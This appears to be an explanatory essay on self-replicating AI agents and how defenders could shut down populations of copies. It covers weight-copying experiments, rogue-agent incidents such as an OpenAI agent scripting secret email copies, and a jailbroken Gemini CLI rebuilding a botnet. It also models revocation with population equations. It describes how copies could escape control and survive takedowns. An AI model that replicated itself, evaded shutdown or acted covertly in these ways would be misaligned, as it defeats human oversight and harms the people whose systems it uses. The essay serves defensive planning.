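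Each copy still needed its host, and some hosts in the chain were linked. One company, Spheron, supplied both the American and the Finnish machines, so two of the four copies would probably have stopped together if it had closed the researchers' account. The researchers could also have shut down all four machines themselves. A planner tracking real copies of a model's weights would want to know about such links, which a list of countries would not show.

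In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from its own host. Nobody had suggested this, and Claude Opus 4.6 did it most often. Several new copies could then have depended on Hugging Face for their installation. Removing the model from the site would have blocked those downloads but left existing copies running, much as shutting down a loader leaves its customers' already installed malware in place. An agent that already had the weights could also send them directly.

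### How much the experiment says about real networks

The researchers deliberately gave each test server one easy flaw, left out the defences that a company would normally have, and told the agents which server to target. Agents in the wild would have to find vulnerable machines with suitable graphics processors, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main obstacle to copying.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who did not take part, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also argued that a 100-gigabyte transfer would be very noticeable on a company's network, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models. They add that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion.

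Both arguments can be right, depending on the network. A 100-gigabyte transfer should look suspicious in an office with no AI servers, but that office probably has no machine that could run the model. The machines best suited to copies of the weights are often on networks where large model files attract little attention.

Smaller models might let copies run on more kinds of machines. In October 2026, Anthropic reported running Gemma4-26B-A4B, a small Google model, across 15 cheap Android TV boxes in tests, according to The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* reports that in a separate test on a controlled virtual network, one model spread another to eight available machines in four out of five attempts.

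Small models could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves but struggled to complete them all. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic found that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, but only in simplified tests that left out some of the security steps. Anthropic predicted that small models could copy themselves autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

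Anthropic warned that such copies would be hard to shut down because they would have no central point to switch off. This would be true of a large population of independent weight copies, but splitting a model across several devices makes each copy more fragile. Suppose a copy needs all 15 of its TV boxes, and each is available 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All 15 will be available together about 86 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁵). If each box is available 95 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 46 per cent. Spare boxes would help if the copy could bring them in without human assistance.

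The company also expected that some future agents might steal model access keys. A weight copy could then use its own small model for simple tasks and a company's stronger model for difficult ones. Revoking the stolen key would make the copy less capable but wouldn't stop it. A planner would have to record that the copy depends on the key for difficult tasks and can fall back on its local weights.

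Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought the possibility worth considering but said nobody yet knew how likely it was. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes both. Their caution seems justified, because a test on a prepared network shows that a technique can work but reveals little about how long a copy would last once people tried to remove it.

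### No documented population in the wild

By late November 2026, nobody had publicly documented a self-sustaining population of AI copies in the wild. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other systems, but that full escape remained hypothetical. Anthropic ran its tests that month under controlled conditions, so they were not an example of such a population in the wild.

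Later incidents do not fill the gap either. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations into November's computer failures at several American companies and the aviation regulator pointed to technical faults, such as a software bug and a router installation. A cabinet secretary had repeated a suggestion that superintelligent AI might be responsible.

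A few quiet copies could exist unnoticed. Scaffold copies would leave requests in a model company's records, where investigators could look for the same instructions under several accounts. Weight copies would leave no such records, so finding one would probably depend on a hosting company or a machine's owner noticing unexplained traffic or graphics processor use.

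## What one revocation would do to a population of AI copies

We have no before-and-after counts for AI copies like those for spam or booters, but a mathematical model can at least show which facts would matter. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka, October 2026) adapts an equation from ecology to agents that acquire computers or model access without permission and use them to run more agents.

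### When a population grows

Crawley and Tanaka count only active systems that can help add more systems. Files on a server don't count until they are running as an agent. An existing agent that joins the effort counts even if it isn't a copy of the others.

Time passes in intervals of length τ, the average duration of one attempt to add copies. In each interval the population loses a fraction μ of its members, for example because they run out of money or a company cuts them off. If the copies work alone, each attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success adds κ copies on average. The population N then changes according to

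τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

The population of copies grows if κq is greater than μ and shrinks if κq is smaller. Its size doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks, because ten times as many copies produce ten times as many additions and ten times as many losses.

Size does matter if the copies work together. They then make one joint attempt per interval, and its chance of success, p(N), rises with their number because they can divide the work and share discoveries. A success adds κ copies for each existing one, so

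τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

The population now grows only if p(N) exceeds μ/κ. A large population may reach that level when a small one of equally capable copies can't. The size at which it does is the critical size, and a population below that size shrinks. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after a zoologist who helped show in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

Crawley and Tanaka propose the formula

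p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ copies and β measures how much extra copies help. In their example, 16 copies succeed 10 per cent of the time, growth requires 20 per cent, and β is 0.035. The critical size is then about 463. A laboratory that tested only 16 copies would see a shrinking population, although 500 copies of the same model would grow.

### Revoking a credential that 700 copies share

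Suppose 1,000 copies are running, 700 of them use the same credential, and the issuer revokes it. All the numbers here are invented. If μ is 0.1 and κ is 0.5, the population grows only if the success rate is above 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

If the copies cooperate and the critical size is 500, the remaining 300 are too few and decline. If they work alone, each with a 0.3 chance of success, they grow at a net rate of 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.05 per interval. They are back to 1,000 after

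ln(1,000/300) / 0.05 ≈ 24 intervals.

These copies recover because the example gives each of them a success rate above the required 0.2. Working alone isn't an advantage in itself, since copies with a success rate of 0.15 would die out even without a revocation.

The cooperating copies may also take a long time to disappear, so defenders could not simply revoke the credential and wait. With β at 0.035, about 244 of the 300 would still be running after 24 intervals. Even if every later attempt failed, 27 would still be running by then.

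Now suppose defenders remove the same 700 copies gradually, on top of the ordinary losses:

| How defenders remove 700 copies | If the copies cooperate | If the copies work alone |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 300 remain and slowly decline | 300 remain and return to 1,000 in about 24 intervals |
| 50 per interval for 14 intervals | About 350 remain and slowly decline | The population stays at 1,000 |
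| 7 per interval for 100 intervals | The population keeps growing | The population keeps growing |

A thousand copies working alone add a net 50 per interval, so removing 50 each interval only keeps their number constant. A single revocation is more effective because it removes copies before they can produce replacements.

### Where the equation fails

Crawley and Tanaka assume that the population loses a constant fraction of its copies in every interval, which is not true when copies share a credential. Suppose the company has a 1 per cent chance of revoking the credential in any interval. The average extra loss is 0.01 × 700, or 7 copies per interval, and a planner who added this average to μ would predict continued growth, as in the last row of the table. But there would be no extra loss until the company revoked the credential, and then 700 copies would stop at once.

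They suggest letting μ change with population size, since a larger population may attract more attention. That would not solve this problem, because the equation also needs a term for sudden loss, like the failure of the shared host in the joint-loss formula.

The critical size is also very uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory, say it is not meant for precise predictions, and do not claim that any present population is near a threshold. They checked it against OpenAI's results for teams of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. Their estimates of β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, each from only three data points. In their example, the lowest estimate gives a critical size of about 1,780 copies and the highest gives 88. A company that left 300 copies running could not tell from this whether the population would grow or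 die out.

Different assumptions about teamwork can even change the direction of the effect. In one variant, copies get in each other's way when there are too many, and the population grows only when it is between about 760 and 2,610. A population of 3,000 would shrink until it settled near 2,610. Cutting it to 2,000 would make it grow back toward the same level, so the takedown would have no lasting effect.

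Under the model, a shared message channel could be a useful target. If 1,000 cooperating copies lost their channel and split into four groups of 250, every group would be below a critical size of 500, even though every copy was still running. But the groups might find another way to communicate, or each might be capable enough to grow without the others.

### What each new copy inherits

A revocation will reach most of a population only if new copies keep using the founder's credential. Suppose 90 per cent of the copies in each generation keep their parent's credential and the rest obtain their own. Revoking the founder's credential would then reach about 90 per cent of the first generation, 59 per cent (0.9⁵) of the fifth and 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) of the tenth. A copy that has obtained its own credential may pass it on to dozens of others, which a planner would list as a new group with its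 own shared dependency.

In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading models could start machines at cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and set up agents that would keep running. Much stronger models have since replaced the best one tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

Copies may not need to pass identity checks if they can use other people's accounts. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google found a server that criminals used to manage more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. A population with access to such a collection could give every copy a different key, so that revoking one key would stop only one copy. But copies that had to return to the collection for replacement keys would all depend on it.

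Stolen access costs money, however. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the average advertised price of an AI account on underground markets more than doubled during 2026. If prices keep rising, copies with little money will have a stronger reason to share accounts.

### Who would rebuild the population

The malware cases are an imperfect guide to AI copies because people ran those botnets and wanted them back. Emotet's operators lost every server and still rebuilt the botnet with Trickbot's help. In Crawley and Tanaka's equation, however, new copies come only from existing ones, so a population that reaches zero stays at zero.

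A person who restarts copies could reverse the decline. In the cooperating example, the population of 300 survivors initially shrinks by about two copies per interval, and it never shrinks by more than three at any size below 500. Someone who started three new copies every interval could therefore bring the population back above its critical size. That person might be the agent's original owner or a stranger with the files. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents that spread by copying their text files, suggests that people might help them for money or out of misguided ideology, and mentions a project whose founder wants to release such agents.

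If one revocation stopped every copy of a runaway agent, the result could be more permanent than the takedown of a botnet whose operators were still free. Those operators lose their income when the botnet stops, so they have a reason to rebuild it. There may be nobody who wants to restart the agent's copies, and its owner may be relieved that they stopped.

Copies could also rebuild without help, as long as some still had a working model. Software can already do much of this work. The AI tool that rebuilt a criminal's botnet servers in six minutes wrote all the code and did about 90 per cent of the troubleshooting, according to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026). The Hacker News' *Russian-Speaking Hacker Uses Google Gemini CLI to Control Botnet* (2026) adds that three text files of about 5 kilobytes were enough to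 recreate the operation on a new server, which makes takedowns less effective.

But the botnet had only eight computers, all in one dental clinic, and the criminal decided when to move it. He also relied on Google's Gemini model. If Google had cut him off beforehand, he would have had to use another model or do the work himself.

The security company Symantec has since described an agent with much less supervision. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that the agent's instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It ran on other people's AI services and searched for more of them, so each compromise could provide the AI access needed for the next. Symantec studied it with a decoy that received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. The company did not say how many real victims the agent had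 compromised, so we can't tell whether the agent was gaining access to services faster than it was losing it.

### The cost of missing a few copies

For copies that work alone, even a very thorough revocation may only delay recovery. At the growth rate in the earlier example, 300 survivors need 24 intervals to return to 1,000, 10 survivors need 92, and a single survivor needs 138. Halving the number of survivors adds about 14 intervals.

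Those figures are averages, and luck matters more when few copies remain. Suppose each copy randomly produces new copies at an average rate of 0.15 per interval and disappears at a rate of 0.1. By a standard result in probability, the chance that the line descending from one survivor eventually dies out is 0.1/0.15, or two thirds. If there are ten survivors and their lines grow or die out independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2 per cent. Reducing ten survivors to one therefore achieves far more than an extra delay of 46 intervals.

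The length of an interval could matter just as much. In a prepared test, Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to copy a model's weights. If an interval lasted an hour, 300 copies working alone would be back to 1,000 in a day. The equation would give about 11,000 after three days, although the copies would probably have run short of suitable machines or money by then. If an interval lasted a week, defenders would have almost six months before the population returned to 1,000.

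### Who has the authority to revoke

Google disabled accounts and other resources belonging to a Chinese-linked espionage group that was using Gemini to design an attack tool. But Help Net Security reports that another such group used software that let it switch between Claude, Gemini and Codex. Three companies would have had to act to cut off all of its model access.

Nobody can order every company and country to act together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that one organisation controls, agents that operate under rules several organisations have agreed, and agents on the open internet. It finds that no party could enforce a shutdown on the open internet once a population of unauthorised copies was established there.

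The botnet cases show that joint action is still possible. In March 2026, American authorities and their partners disrupted four botnets that had infected millions of devices. The American warrants covered domains registered in the United States, virtual servers and other infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026). In November, Google shut down the servers behind XCPE, a backdoor in the built-in software of Android TV boxes that had enrolled more than 1.3 million devices (Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026)). Both actions targeted servers that the botnets' operators controlled. Taking down copies with separate hosts and model accounts would require many more decisions.

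The company that notices the harm may also have no control over the agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026, but OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, did not detect the unusual activity until 19 July, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI could switch those agents off because it was running them. If they had been copies running under several customers' accounts, investigators would have had to identify the model companies before asking anyone to revoke access.

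*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four tabletop exercises in which players acted as senior American officials during a massive cyberattack. They learned only in the second half that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. The response they preferred depended heavily on whom they blamed, and some of the responses were incompatible. Players wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, but thought the United States lacked both the plan and the means to carry it out. They also noted that the government would depend on network owners for information. These are opinions from players in two-hour exercises, but the dependence on private companies matches what happened in July 2026.

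### Lawful users of the same service

If copies are using a stolen key, revoking it also cuts off the person or company it belongs to. That disruption is often minor, since the owner can get a new key. Leaving the key active can do much more harm. The AI research organisation METR lost a model key to an attacker, who used it for about three weeks and consumed credits worth an estimated $600,000, according to Biometric Update. The owner can also appear responsible for what the thief does.

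Trying to block unsupervised agents across a whole service would put many more lawful users at risk. Suppose a model company has 100,000 customers running agents, and 100 of those accounts belong to unsupervised copies. A filter catches 95 per cent of the copies' accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would flag 95 accounts correctly and 999 wrongly, and miss five. The company could ask the flagged customers to confirm that they were supervising their agents before closing any accounts, but that would give the copies time to prepare.

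### How far to rely on shared dependencies

The main argument for revoking a shared dependency is that defenders don't have to find every copy. Replacing what the copies lose may also be expensive, since Google considers the cost of good models and computing power one of the main barriers for criminals who want to use AI.

The best time to use this advantage is early, while most copies still use what they inherited. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that hosting companies, model companies and payment services prepare in advance for the same reason. It also warns of natural selection. Copies with their own accounts survive a revocation, and if they pass on the instructions that led them to get the accounts, later generations will be harder to stop. Repeated revocations could then leave a population with few shared dependencies, even if no copy planned this.

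The argument is much weaker for weight copies, which a model company can't cut off, and for any population whose accounts nobody has mapped. A revocation that stops 70 per cent of the known copies may look like a success while the rest recover. A company about to revoke a widely shared key should therefore first look for other accounts the copies have used, and ask the providers of those accounts to act at the same time. If the search would take weeks, revoking the known key immediately may be better, because the copies could use that time to become independent.

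Before anything goes wrong, organisations can also make their own agents easier to stop. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting the number of agents running, their computing power and their total spending. These limits bind only agents that still use the organisation's resources, so they would work best alongside controls that stop agents from opening accounts elsewhere.

If an organisation ran all its agents on one credential, it could easily stop them together by revoking it, but this would interrupt all their lawful work. Anyone who stole the credential would also gain all the agents' access. Vinay Thakker, of the software company KloudStax, recommends giving agents their own identities and attaching the person's identity when an agent acts for someone, according to Help Net Security. The organisation could then stop one agent without affecting the others, or find and stop every agent acting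 for the same person.
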